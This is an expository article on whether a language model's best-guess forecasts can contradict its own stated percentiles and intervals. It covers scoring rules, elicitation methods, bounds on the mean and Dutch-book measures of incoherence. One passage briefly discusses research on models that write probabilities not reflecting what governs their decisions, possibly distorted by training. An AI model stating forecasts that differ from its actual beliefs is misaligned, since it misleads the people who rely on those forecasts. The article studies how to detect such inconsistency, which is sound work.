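# Contradictions between a language model's point predictions and its stated quantiles

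## Point predictions, quantiles and the ways a language model can state them

People now use language models to forecast quantities such as inflation, epidemic case counts or the price of silver. They can ask a model for a single best guess, called a point prediction, or for a range or list of percentiles that shows how uncertain the quantity is. Both answers describe the same unknown quantity, so each limits what the other can be, and sometimes they contradict each other. For example, a model might give 40 days as the median time to a delivery, meaning the delivery is equally likely to arrive earlier or later, but give 30 days as the 90th percentile, meaning it has a 90% chance of arriving within 30 days. These answers can't both be right, because the 90th percentile can't be lower than the median.

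### One distribution, several best guesses

A probability distribution gives the probability that an unknown quantity falls in any given range. For example, a forecaster might be sure that a machine part on order will arrive within 100 days and think day 20 the most likely. If the forecaster's probability rises in a straight line from zero at day 0 to a peak at day 20, then falls in a straight line to zero at day 100, its graph is a lopsided triangle, and the probability of any range of days can be found with simple geometry.

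| Feature of the distribution | Days |
|---|---|
| Mode (the likeliest value, at the peak) | 20 |
| Median (half the probability on each side) | 36.8 |
| Mean (the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability) | 40 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 10 and 80 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 14.1 and 71.7 |

A percentile, or more generally a quantile, is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50th percentile. A prediction interval is a pair of bounds with a stated chance of containing the outcome. Here 10 to 80 days is a 90% interval with 5% left over at each end. But 0 to 71.7 days is also a 90% interval, so a request for "a 90% interval" is ambiguous unless the asker specifies how to split the remaining 10%.

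The forecaster has even more freedom in choosing a best guess, and could answer 20, 37 or 40 while staying consistent with the same distribution. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that the right choice depends on how the asker penalises errors. The mean is best under squared error and the median under absolute error. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a forecaster who knew the process and always gave the true mean with one who gave 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant forecast had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median in that process is less than half the mean. Under squared error, the true mean did much better. Gneiting concluded that anyone who requests a point forecast should either name the feature of the distribution they want or disclose the penalty beforehand. For the machine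 part, a best guess of 20 and a median of 37 seem contradictory only if one assumes the best guess was meant to be the median.

### Scoring a stated quantile

Quantiles have a penalty of their own, the pinball loss. For a quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), a stated value q and an outcome y, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, write it as

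loss = max( τ × (y − q), (1 − τ) × (q − y) ).

Suppose the forecaster gives 72 days as the 90th percentile. If the part arrives on day 82, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it arrives on day 62, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. This asymmetry makes the true quantile the best answer. Raising the stated value by a day adds 0.1 to the loss when the outcome falls below it and subtracts 0.9 when the outcome falls above it. The two effects balance when an outcome below is nine times as likely as one above, which happens at the 90th percentile. At τ = 0.5 the formula is half the absolute error, so the median minimizes expected absolute error. *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (2021) adds the technical condition that the distributions considered must have a finite mean.

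A scoring rule is proper if reporting their actual beliefs gives forecasters the best expected score under those beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

A proper scoring rule encourages sincere forecasts only from a forecaster that wants a good score. Experimenters can give people that incentive by paying them according to the score. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that this approach is hard to justify with a language model, because nobody knows what, if anything, the model prefers, and a simulated payment is hard to make credible. A proper score still measures how good a model's forecasts are, but it doesn't guarantee that they are sincere.

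### Three ways to read a distribution from a model

The easiest way to get a distribution from a language model is to have the model write it in its answer. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as measles cases and house prices, then joined the five numbers into a curve. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked only for the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval.

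Another way is repeated sampling, in which the researcher puts the same question to the model many times in fresh sessions and treats the spread of the answers as the distribution. Piskorz and colleagues used 100 answers per question to estimate means, medians and outer quantiles. Results depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most likely wording, and at temperature zero it hardly ever does.

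Instead of sampling, the researcher can read the model's probabilities directly. A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) multiplied these probabilities digit by digit to get a distribution over numbers. The probability that a number lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is the probability of writing "1", times that of a decimal point after "1", times that of "0" after "1.". They also had to add a marker at the end of each number, because otherwise the probability of "12" would include those of 120 and 1,200. Outsiders often lack the access this method needs. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that most commercial providers reveal probabilities for only the few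 most likely tokens.

Because a language model writes numbers digit by digit, its answer at temperature zero may not be the mean, the median or even the mode of its own token probabilities. Suppose a model spreads 40% of its probability evenly over the numbers from 10 to 19, puts 35% on 25 and scatters the rest elsewhere. If it always takes the most likely next digit, it will start with "1" and end up at a number with a 4% chance instead of 25. Piskorz and colleagues therefore treated the temperature-zero answer as a separate target from the mean and the median when they tried to predict a model's output from its internal state. It was the hardest of the three to recover, with a squared error of 0.015 against 0.006 for the mean and the median.

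### Why the readings disagree

Sampling and token probabilities should agree at temperature one, because the model draws its answers from those probabilities. Requeima and colleagues found a close match, though their construction did not guarantee one. The two differ when someone changes the temperature or when the model writes out reasoning before the number. With reasoning, the probabilities of the final digits depend on the text before them, and a single transcript contains only one of many texts the model could have written.

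A written distribution is text about probabilities, and nothing in the way a model works forces a written "30%" to match how often the model would give that answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave the older model GPT-4o a distribution with 70% on A and 30% on B. The model wrote 70 and 30 when asked to describe it, but answered A all 200 times it was asked to draw one outcome. The mismatch was already present in the token probabilities. For some of their targets, undoing it would have required a temperature of about 17, but the provider allowed at most 2. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a similar mismatch in a small open model, which put a probability of 67.8% on writing "Heads" after being told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time.

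Jang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate version, the distance between the requested and produced distributions grew at each of these stages, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect in the model family where the researchers could check.

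These experiments asked for random draws, but forecasting questions usually don't. If a perfect forecaster with the triangular distribution above were asked a hundred times for the median delivery date, it would answer 37 every time. The answers would have no spread, even though the forecaster's uncertainty ran from 10 days to 80. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they asked Llama-3.3-70B where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly. At low temperature, 300 separate requests for one destination all produced Chicago O'Hare, whereas the distributions that the same model wrote out covered 35 airports. They interpret the single answers as the model's point estimate, which seems right. The spread of sampled answers can stand in for uncertainty about the outcome only if the prompt asks for a simulated outcome. If the prompt asks for a best guess, the spread shows how much that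 guess varies from one sample to the next.

Distributions that a model writes out usually match real human data better than those taken from its token probabilities or sampled answers. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict the spread of people's answers, found written distributions more accurate than token probabilities for every instruction-trained model it covered. Jang and colleagues found that one written distribution per survey question was about twice as close to the real responses as pooled answers from a hundred simulated respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency for most general-purpose models, but the reverse for models built to imitate human behaviour. One of those, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it wrote the distribution down.

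All of this evidence concerns choices among options or the imitation of survey respondents, and none of it compares a numerical best guess with written quantiles. It still makes it reasonable to expect that the two could disagree, and it gives a reason to compare answers of the same kind first, such as a written median and written percentiles, before bringing in samples.

### Asking for the numbers together or apart

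Even written answers depend on how the researcher collects them. In joint elicitation the model gives every number in one response, while in separate elicitation it gives each number in its own session, without seeing the others. Most practical use is separate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, note that forecasting systems usually get each question independently, and can then give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than of winning by at least 1%. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used separate sessions by default because different users ask different questions and share no context.

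*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared the two procedures on recent models, using statements about invented people. A man cannot be more likely to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club than to drive a long-haul truck. In four set-ups of GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combined statement scored 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher relative to the simple one when the model rated each in its own session. All four differences were below the five points that Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter. The differences are also averages, so they don't show how many individual answers broke the rule.

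Jhang acknowledges that the comparison does not separate two explanations. Separate sessions add random variation between calls, and a joint prompt makes the constraint obvious. In a joint answer the model also writes each number after the earlier ones, so it can fit the 90th percentile to a median it has already given. Consistent joint answers may therefore show only that the model can keep a list in order. Separate answers are a harder test of whether the numbers come from one underlying forecast, but a contradiction between two single answers may be just noise, and it takes repeated sessions to tell.

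### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and honesty

Accuracy, calibration and usefulness are easy to confuse. Accuracy compares a forecast with what happened. If a part arrives on day 38, a point prediction of day 37 was accurate. Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies over many forecasts, so about nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome. For the best of the eleven models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested, 79.1% did. A calibrated forecaster can still be of little help, for instance if it quotes the supplier's whole historical range for every order.

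A set of statements is coherent if at least one probability distribution makes all of them true. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, but no question about those stocks will expose an inconsistency in it. Similarly, someone who answers "day 5" for the mean, the median and every percentile of the machine part's arrival time is coherent, even if the part arrives on day 60 and the forecast proves badly wrong.

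A forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes, but honest forecasts can still be incoherent. Suppose a planner is asked for the 90th percentile of a delivery time, thinks of the supplier's good record and answers 30 days. Asked a little later for the median, the planner thinks of a strike at the port and answers 40. The planner meant both answers but had never considered the record and the strike together. A salesman who privately expects 60 days but gives the customer a tidy set of percentiles centred on 20 is coherent but dishonest. Yamin and colleagues similarly distinguish between a language model that holds inaccurate beliefs in good faith and one that writes probabilities that don't reflect whatever governs its decisions, perhaps because its training taught it to distort them.

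Of the four, only coherence can be checked as soon as the model gives its numbers. Accuracy and calibration require outcomes, and honesty requires independent evidence of belief, which is hard even to define for a language model. Coherence is therefore an attractive test for forecasts about next year or the next decade. It shows whether a model's statements about one quantity are consistent, but it is much less clear that it can test honesty, since the planner would fail and the salesman would pass. Andrews and Sarkar call coherence a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything the model believes. An examiner would need to know more before counting a best guess that contradicts the model's own quantiles as evidence of dishonesty.

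## Which combinations of a point and quantiles are impossible

A best guess and a list of percentiles are impossible together only if no probability distribution fits them all. Finding one distribution that fits, however strange, is enough to show that they are compatible. Few suspicious answers are impossible by this standard. Many become impossible only under an added assumption, such as that the quantity has a maximum or that its distribution has a single peak, and others are just unusual.

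| What the forecaster states | Status |
|---|---|
| A higher percentile with a lower value than a lower percentile | Impossible |
| Two percentiles with the same value | Possible if one exact value has enough probability |
| Equal-tailed intervals that don't nest | Impossible |
| Shortest intervals that don't nest | Impossible if the distribution has a single peak and no flat stretches |
| A median outside an interval of more than 50% | Impossible |
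| A mode outside an interval | Possible, unless the interval is the shortest one and the distribution has a single peak |
| A mean outside an interval | Possible, unless known limits on the outcome prevent it |
| A best guess that differs from the stated median | Impossible only if the best guess is also a median and some probability lies between the two |
| A best guess on the opposite side of the median from the longer tail | Unusual |

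### Percentiles out of order

Quantile crossing, in which a higher percentile has a lower value than a lower percentile, is impossible under any distribution. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026), a paper on share prices, gives the example of an opening price with a 10th percentile of 95, a median of 105 and a 90th percentile of 100. If 100 is the 90th percentile, the price has at least a 90% chance of being 100 or less. Every such price is also below 105, so the chance of a price below 105 must be at least 90% too. But if 105 is the median, that chance is at most 50%. A bettor could use the two contradictory statements to make a sure profit.

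Two different percentiles can have the same value if that value is likely enough. By Gneiting's definition, x is a quantile at level τ if the outcome has at most a τ chance of falling below x and at least a τ chance of being x or less. Suppose a forecaster gives 3 as both the 75th and the 90th percentile of the number of children in a family. The chance of fewer than 3 is then at most 75% and the chance of 3 or fewer is at least 90%, so the chance of exactly 3 is at least 15%, which is possible. A temperature can take any value in a range, and no exact value would normally have a 15% chance, so equal 75th and 90th percentiles for a temperature would be a contradiction unless the forecaster had rounded.

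Practical checks tend to allow ties. Hubverse's *Check that quantile and cdf output type values of model output data*, a rule in software for projects that collect forecasts, requires only that the values not decrease as the percentiles rise. *A Bayesian quantile mixed model for bounded discrete outcomes* (2026) also allows ties between whole numbers when it checks for crossings.

### Intervals that don't nest

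Whether an 80% interval must contain the 50% interval for the same quantity depends on how the forecaster chose the ends. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) distinguishes the equal-tailed interval, which leaves the same probability above and below it, from the shortest interval that has the stated chance of containing the outcome.

An equal-tailed interval is a pair of percentiles. The 50% interval runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th. If the 80% interval doesn't contain the 50% interval, two percentiles have crossed and the answers are impossible.

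Shortest intervals at different probability levels can fail to nest, or even to overlap, without contradicting each other. Suppose a court has a 40% chance of ruling on the first day of its session and a 60% chance of ruling between day 10 and day 14, with the probability spread evenly over each period. The shortest 40% interval is the first day. The shortest 60% interval is day 10 to day 14, because an interval that reached into both periods would have to include the empty days between them.

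If a distribution rises steadily to one peak and then falls steadily, its shortest interval at any level contains the shortest intervals at all lower levels. *Highest Posterior Density Intervals of Unimodal Distributions* (2024) describes how each shortest interval contains exactly the values whose density, or probability per unit, is above some cut-off. Capturing more probability means lowering the cut-off, which adds values and removes none. This can fail if the density has flat stretches. Brehmer and Gneiting note that if a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, every interval of the right length within that range is a shortest one. A forecaster could then give 0 to 0.5 as the 50% interval and 0.4 to 1 as the 60% interval.

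For the same quantity, a 90% interval can't be narrower than a 50% interval if both are equal-tailed. The same is true if each is the shortest interval at its level, because the 90% interval also has at least a 50% chance of containing the outcome, so the shortest 50% interval can't be wider. But the 90% interval can be narrower if the forecaster is free to choose how the probability outside each interval is split between the two sides. For example, 10 to 20 is a 90% interval and 15 to 100 is a 50% interval if the forecaster puts 5% below 10, 45% between 10 and 15, 45% between 15 and 20, and 5% between 20 and 100. Few forecasters would choose such intervals, but an examiner who asked only for "a 90% interval" and "a 50% interval" can't call them contradictory.

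### The target of the best guess

The discussion so far has not involved the best guess. Whether a best guess can fit the stated quantiles depends on which feature of the distribution it reports, such as the mean or the median. The best feature to report depends on the penalty for errors.

Gneiting's simulated asset price shows how far apart the best forecasts under different penalties can be. On a day when the distribution's mean is 100, roughly its 68th percentile, its median is 46. If the penalty is the error as a share of the forecast, the best forecast is 237, roughly the 88th percentile. If the penalty is the error as a share of the outcome, the best forecast is as close to zero as possible, roughly the 0th percentile. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this last penalty.

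Lopsided penalties such as the pinball loss allow even more values to be the best guess. Any value between the smallest and largest possible outcomes is a quantile at some level, so it is the best guess under some penalty. An examiner who doesn't know which penalty the guess was meant to minimize can therefore reject it only if it lies outside that range.

The mode is the hardest target to specify with a penalty. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025), which deals with language models that write numbers, pairs it with a penalty that counts every miss equally. That works for counts, but an exact hit on a continuous quantity has probability zero, so every forecast does equally badly. Gneiting left open whether some other penalty would work. Heinrich later proved that none does if the distribution can have any density, as *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) recounts.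 Someone who wants the mode of a continuous quantity therefore has to ask for it by name.

With a language model, the answer at temperature zero may match none of these targets, which is why Piskorz and colleagues treated it separately.

### A best guess outside the interval

If an interval has more than a 50% chance of containing the outcome, the median must lie within it, however the forecaster splits the remaining probability between the tails. If the median were above the upper end, at least half the probability would lie at or above the median, and therefore outside the interval, leaving at most half inside. The same reasoning applies to a median below the lower end.

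The mode is less constrained by the quantiles. If a machine breaks down at random, once every 10 days on average, the density of the waiting time is highest at zero and falls from there, so the mode is 0 days. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from half a day to 30 days and excludes the mode. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23 days and includes the mode, as it must for any distribution with a single peak. Brehmer and Gneiting use a falling density of this kind to show that equal-tailed and shortest intervals differ.

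The mean can lie far outside the range between the stated quantiles. For example, a raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning 10,000 and a 99% chance of winning nothing has a mean payout of 100, but its 5th and 95th percentiles are both zero. A forecaster who gives "0 to 0" as the 90% interval and 100 as the mean has described the ticket correctly. A rare outcome can shift the mean a long way without changing any of the stated percentiles, and how far depends on how extreme that outcome can be.

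### How percentiles limit the mean

Official statistics often include a group's percentiles but not its mean. In *Quantile-Only Regression*, Iwasawa and Nakanishi (2026) worked out what can be inferred about the mean from these percentiles. Their method applies equally well to a forecast.

Suppose the law requires a permit office to decide every application within 200 days. A forecaster gives 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 days as the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the time to a decision. Together with the limits of 0 and 200, these numbers divide the range into six intervals. The forecast fixes the probability of each interval, but not how that probability is spread within it. The mean is smallest when all of each interval's probability is at its lower end, and largest when it is all at the upper end.

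| Share of probability | Between (days) | Added to the mean at the lower end | Added to the mean at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 and 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 15% | 20 and 30 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 30 and 40 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 25% | 40 and 60 | 10 | 15 |
| 15% | 60 and 100 | 9 | 15 |
| 10% | 100 and 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 39.5 | 66.5 |

The mean must therefore lie between 39.5 and 66.5 days. In general, for quantiles q₁ to q_K at levels τ₁ to τ_K, with the smallest and largest possible outcomes as q₀ and q_K₊₁ and with τ₀ = 0 and τ_K₊₁ = 1,

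lowest mean = sum of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × qₖ

highest mean = sum of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × qₖ₊₁

where k runs from 0 to K. Iwasawa and Nakanishi proved that these limits can't be improved. Every value between them, including the two ends, is the mean of some distribution that has the stated percentiles. The same approach gives bounds from the histograms that professional forecasters fill in for economic surveys.

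The percentiles set an upper limit on the mean only because of the legal deadline. Without it, the slowest tenth of decisions could take any length of time. If 1% of the probability in the arrangement with a mean of 39.5 moves from day 100 to day 10,000, the percentiles stay the same but the mean rises by 99 days. Moving that 1% even later can raise the mean to any higher value. For a quantity that can also fall without limit, such as a company's profit, the percentiles set no lower limit either, so they exclude no mean at all.

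| Stated percentiles | Limits on the outcome | Possible means |
|---|---|---|
| 10th and 90th | 0 and 200 | 26 to 102 |
| 25th, 50th and 75th | 0 and 200 | 32.5 to 82.5 |
| All five | 0 and 200 | 39.5 to 66.5 |
| All five | 0, no upper limit | 39.5 and above |
| All five | None | Any value |

Adding percentiles narrows the range, especially where the distribution is most spread out. The block above the 90th percentile accounts for 10 of the 27 days between the two bounds. If the forecaster also gave 150 days as the 99th percentile, the range would shrink to 22 days. Iwasawa and Nakanishi similarly found that using five percentiles of US mathematics scores instead of three substantially reduced the uncertainty in their estimates.

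When a quantity has no fixed floor or ceiling, no mean forecast can strictly contradict a 10th and a 90th percentile. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used language models' mean forecasts together with those two percentiles for effects measured in standard deviations, which have no such limits. The means and the 90th percentiles carried different information, since choosing the top tenth of questions by 90th percentile instead of by mean would have changed between 21% and 40% of the choices.

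If a researcher takes the distribution from a model's sampled answers, it can have no limits even when the real quantity does. *Decoding-based Regression* points out that a model may have a tiny chance of writing an enormous number, whatever the true range. A few such samples can shift the average drastically while barely moving the percentiles.

The mean and the median can't differ by more than one standard deviation, even if the outcome has no upper or lower limit, as a teaching page from East Carolina University explains. The page also shows that the gap can come arbitrarily close to one standard deviation. For example, ten observations at −1 and eleven at +1 have a median of 1, a mean of about 0.05 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. This bound provides an easy extra check when a model states a standard deviation along with its median and mean.

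### One best guess under three targets

Suppose the permit forecaster's best guess is 35 days. This can't be the mean, because it is 4.5 days below the lowest mean that the percentiles allow. That minimum depends on the fact that a decision can't take less than zero days. A mean of 35 would still be impossible if any one of the five percentiles were removed, but it would be possible if the forecaster had given only the 25th, 50th and 75th.

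The forecaster's 35 can be a median only if no probability lies between 35 and 40. The forecaster gave 40 as the median, so at most half the probability lies below 40. If 35 is also a median, at least half lies at 35 or below, which leaves none in between. For example, the office might never issue decisions on days 36 to 39 because of a holiday. Without a reason like this, a forecaster who gives both 35 and 40 as medians of the same quantity has made two different forecasts.

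A mode of 35 days is plausible. The block from 30 to 40 days holds 25% of the probability, or 2.5% a day on average, which is more than any other block. The percentiles alone don't exclude a mode elsewhere, since a narrow spike at day 150 could be taller than anything around day 35. But if the distribution has a single peak, the mode must lie between 25 and about 48 days. If the peak were at day 55, for instance, the density would keep rising until then, so it would be at least 2.5% a day from day 40 to day 55. That adds up to at least 37.5%, but the forecast puts only 25% between days 40 and 60.

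The implied percentile of a point prediction is the share of the stated distribution that lies below it. It describes the prediction's position without assuming a target. The permit forecast shows only that between 25% and 50% of the probability lies below 35, so a single figure requires an assumption about how the probability is spread between 30 and 40. The simplest assumption is an even spread, which amounts to linear interpolation. Since 35 is halfway from 30 to 40, its implied percentile is halfway from 25 to 50, or 37.5.

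A forecaster's implied percentile should always be 50 if they report medians, but not if they report means. Spreading the probability evenly within each of the six blocks gives the permit forecast a mean of 53 days, which has an implied percentile of 66. The default method of Iwasawa and Nakanishi, which counts everything below the 10th percentile as 20 days and everything above the 90th as 100, gives a mean of 49 days and an implied percentile of 61. An examiner who expected 50 would think either percentile was too high, even though the forecaster had made no mistake.

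### A best guess that conflicts with the skew

The permit percentiles stretch further upward than downward. One measure of this is the quartile skewness, which compares the distances from the median to the 75th and 25th percentiles:

quartile skewness = (Q75 + Q25 − 2 × Q50) / (Q75 − Q25)

For the permit forecast, the measure is (60 + 30 − 80) / 30 = 0.33. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the quartiles are equally far from the median. It can also be calculated from other pairs of quantiles. The 10th and 90th percentiles give (100 + 20 − 80) / 80 = 0.5, so the asymmetry grows towards the tails.

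A mean below the median does not contradict quantiles with an upward skew if the lower tail is heavy enough. Suppose a company's profit next year, in millions, has the same five percentiles as the permit forecast, and so the same quartile skewness of 0.33. In the worst tenth of outcomes, the company loses a lawsuit and has an average loss of 200, while the best tenth averages a profit of 110. If the probability between the stated percentiles is spread evenly, the upper nine-tenths of outcomes add 48 to the mean and the worst tenth subtracts 20. The mean is 28, below both the median of 40 and the 25th percentile of 30. If the average loss were 400, the mean would be 8, outside the 80% interval.

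The quartile skewness doesn't reflect the lawsuit because it uses only the middle half of the distribution. So a mean below the median doesn't contradict an upward skew in the stated percentiles unless something else limits the lower tail. The permit forecast has such a limit, since a decision can't take less than zero days. Even there, the mean could be between 39.5 and 40, but only if nearly all the probability were at the lower ends of the blocks.

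The textbook rule that a right-skewed distribution has a mean above its median can fail even when skew is measured over the whole distribution. Von Hippel (2005) gives an example using the standard measure of skew, which cubes each value's distance from the mean. In a 2002 US survey, the number of adults in a household was skewed to the right, but its mean was below its median. About 38% of households were below the median and only 13% were above it, with the rest exactly on it. The larger group below pulled the mean down, while a few very large households skewed the distribution to the right.

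The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, also breaks the rule for more than 30% of its possible averages. Suppose a road junction has an average of 0.75 accidents a year. The chance of no accidents in a year is 47%, the chance of exactly one is 35% and the chance of more is 17%. The median is 1, which is above the mean even though the distribution has a long right tail. The quartiles are 0, 1 and 1, so the quartile skewness is −1, the lowest possible value. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles, which are 0 and 2, gives a skewness of 0. An examiner could therefore find the same forecast skewed upward, downward or not at all, depending on the measure.

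Violations of the usual order are rarer and milder for continuous quantities. According to von Hippel, the order holds in a large class of single-peaked distributions, including several standard ones. A mean on the unexpected side of the median is therefore a reason to ask what the forecaster thinks about the tails. If the best guess is a mode, a guess above the median of an upward-skewed distribution is similarly surprising, and a second peak can explain it.

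### Rounding, whole numbers and logarithms

Rounding can make a possible answer look impossible, even when the calculation is correct. All the permit percentiles are multiples of ten, so the forecaster may have rounded them. If the unrounded values were 15, 25, 35, 55 and 95, the lowest possible mean would be 35.0 instead of 39.5, and a best guess of 35 would be just possible. This is very unlikely, because every percentile would have to have been rounded up by the maximum amount, but a careful test should still allow for rounding before an answer is labeled impossible.

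Language models tend to give round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested models on investment advice and found that, without web search, 89–100% of the percentages in their suggested portfolios were multiples of 5. With web search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family. These percentages were portfolio allocations rather than forecasts, so models could round their stated percentiles more or less often.

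Rounding can make a point prediction differ slightly from the mean of a model's stated distribution. In an answer recorded in Jhang's study, GPT-6.1 gave a 2% probability that an invented man was both a truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club. Asked again without seeing that answer, it gave five weighted estimates of the same probability, from 0.5% to 5%. Their weighted median was exactly 2%, and their weighted mean was 1.925%, which rounds to 2%. Requiring an exact match with the mean would have wrongly flagged a contradiction. Jhang uses this single case to illustrate the format, and it doesn't show how often the two kinds of answer agree.

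Rounding two percentiles to different units can put them in the wrong order. For example, a median of 104 and a 90th percentile of 120 become 104 and 100 if the forecaster rounds only the second to the nearest 50. This is a particular risk when a model answers in separate sessions, because it may round differently in each. Rounding both percentiles to the same unit can make them equal but can't reverse their order.

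When the quantity being predicted is a whole number, a quantile can have more than one correct value. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four intervals qualify as its equal-tailed 80% interval: 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3. Their chances of containing the count range from 80% to 100%, but the usual score for intervals rates all four equally on average. Both 1 and 2 are valid medians, so a best guess of 1 is consistent with a stated median of 2. The mean is 1.5, which the count can never equal, so an examiner could reject a best guess of 1.5 as impossible if the model was reporting a mode, but not if it was reporting a mean.

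Forecasters often use a logarithmic scale for quantities that can vary by large factors, such as epidemic case counts. As Gneiting notes, quantiles carry over when the scale changes, as long as the order of the values stays the same. If the median number of cases is 100, the median of the logarithm is the logarithm of 100. Means and modes generally don't carry over. For example, a forecast might be bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, with a median of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. The mean, median and mode coincide on that scale, but in ordinary numbers the mode is 37, the median 100 and the mean 165, and the quartile skewness rises from 0 to 0.32. A model that worked in logarithms for one answer and in ordinary numbers for another could give best guesses of 100 and 165 from the same forecast.

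Averaging the logarithms and converting the result back to ordinary numbers never gives more than the ordinary mean. If a model gave 165 as the converted average and 100 as the ordinary mean, no distribution could have both.

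## Measuring incoherence as a guaranteed loss

Some contradictions are more severe than others, so a test that only counts them loses information. One way to grade their severity is to treat each probability the forecaster states as the price of a bet. If the probabilities contradict each other, a bettor can combine bets at these prices into a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The largest profit the bettor can guarantee measures how incoherent the forecaster's answers are.

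### Betting against crossed quantiles

The model in the earlier example gave 40 days as the median time to a delivery and 30 days as the 90th percentile. The 90th percentile implies a 90% chance of delivery within 30 days, so $0.90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the delivery arrives by then. The median implies that a ticket for delivery within 40 days is worth $0.50. A bettor who sells the model the first ticket and buys the second from it collects a net $0.40 up front.

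| Delivery arrives | Bettor pays on the 30-day ticket | Bettor collects on the 40-day ticket | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | $1 | $1 | $0.40 |
| After 30 days but within 40 | $0 | $1 | $1.40 |
| After 40 days | $0 | $0 | $0.40 |

The bettor makes at least $0.40 in every case. Each ticket has a stake of $1, so the guaranteed profit is $0.20 per dollar staked. For any two crossed quantiles, the guaranteed profit per dollar is half the difference between their levels.

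If the delivery time is a whole number of days and delivery on day 40 is likely, the bettor instead buys a ticket for delivery before day 40. That ticket is worth at most $0.50, and it pays whenever the 30-day ticket does.

### De Finetti's theorem

The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that stated probabilities allow a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem for a finite list of events with known logical relations. The stated probabilities allow no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution gives every event on the list its stated probability.

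In symbols, event i has the stated probability pᵢ, and the bettor chooses a stake bᵢ, which is negative for a bet against the event. If eᵢ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the bettor's profit is

profit = sum of bᵢ × (eᵢ − pᵢ).

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum positive for every way the events can turn out.

The proof uses a geometric description of coherence, which *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) also traces to de Finetti. The two events, delivery within 30 days and delivery within 40, can turn out as (1, 1), (0, 1) or (0, 0), but not as (1, 0), since a delivery within 30 days is also within 40. On a graph with the two probabilities as its axes, the three possible results are the corners of a triangle. A probability distribution gives each corner a weight, and the probabilities of the two events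 are the weighted average of the corners. The possible averages are exactly the points in the triangle, so a forecast is coherent if and only if it lies there. The crossed forecast, (0.9, 0.5), lies outside.

No set of bets can guarantee a profit against a forecast inside the triangle. Such a forecast is a weighted average of the corners. If those weights are used as probabilities, the price of each bet equals the probability of its event, so any set of bets has an average profit of zero and can't make a profit at every corner.

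If the forecast lies outside the triangle, a straight line separates the two. The bettor chooses stakes that point across the line, from the forecast towards the triangle. Every corner lies further in that direction than the forecast, and the extra distance is the profit if that corner comes true. For the delivery, the direction is −1 on the first event and +1 on the second, which means selling the first ticket and buying the second. The crossed forecast scores −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4 in that direction and the corners score 0, 1 and 0, so the differences are 0.4, 1.4 and 0.4, the same profits as in the table. With more events, the triangle becomes a solid in more dimensions and a flat surface replaces the line, but the argument is the same.

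Andrews stresses that "if, and only if" matters in practice. A tester who checks only a few rules, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, may miss a contradiction that involves some other rule. If a set of answers allows no Dutch book, no other test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

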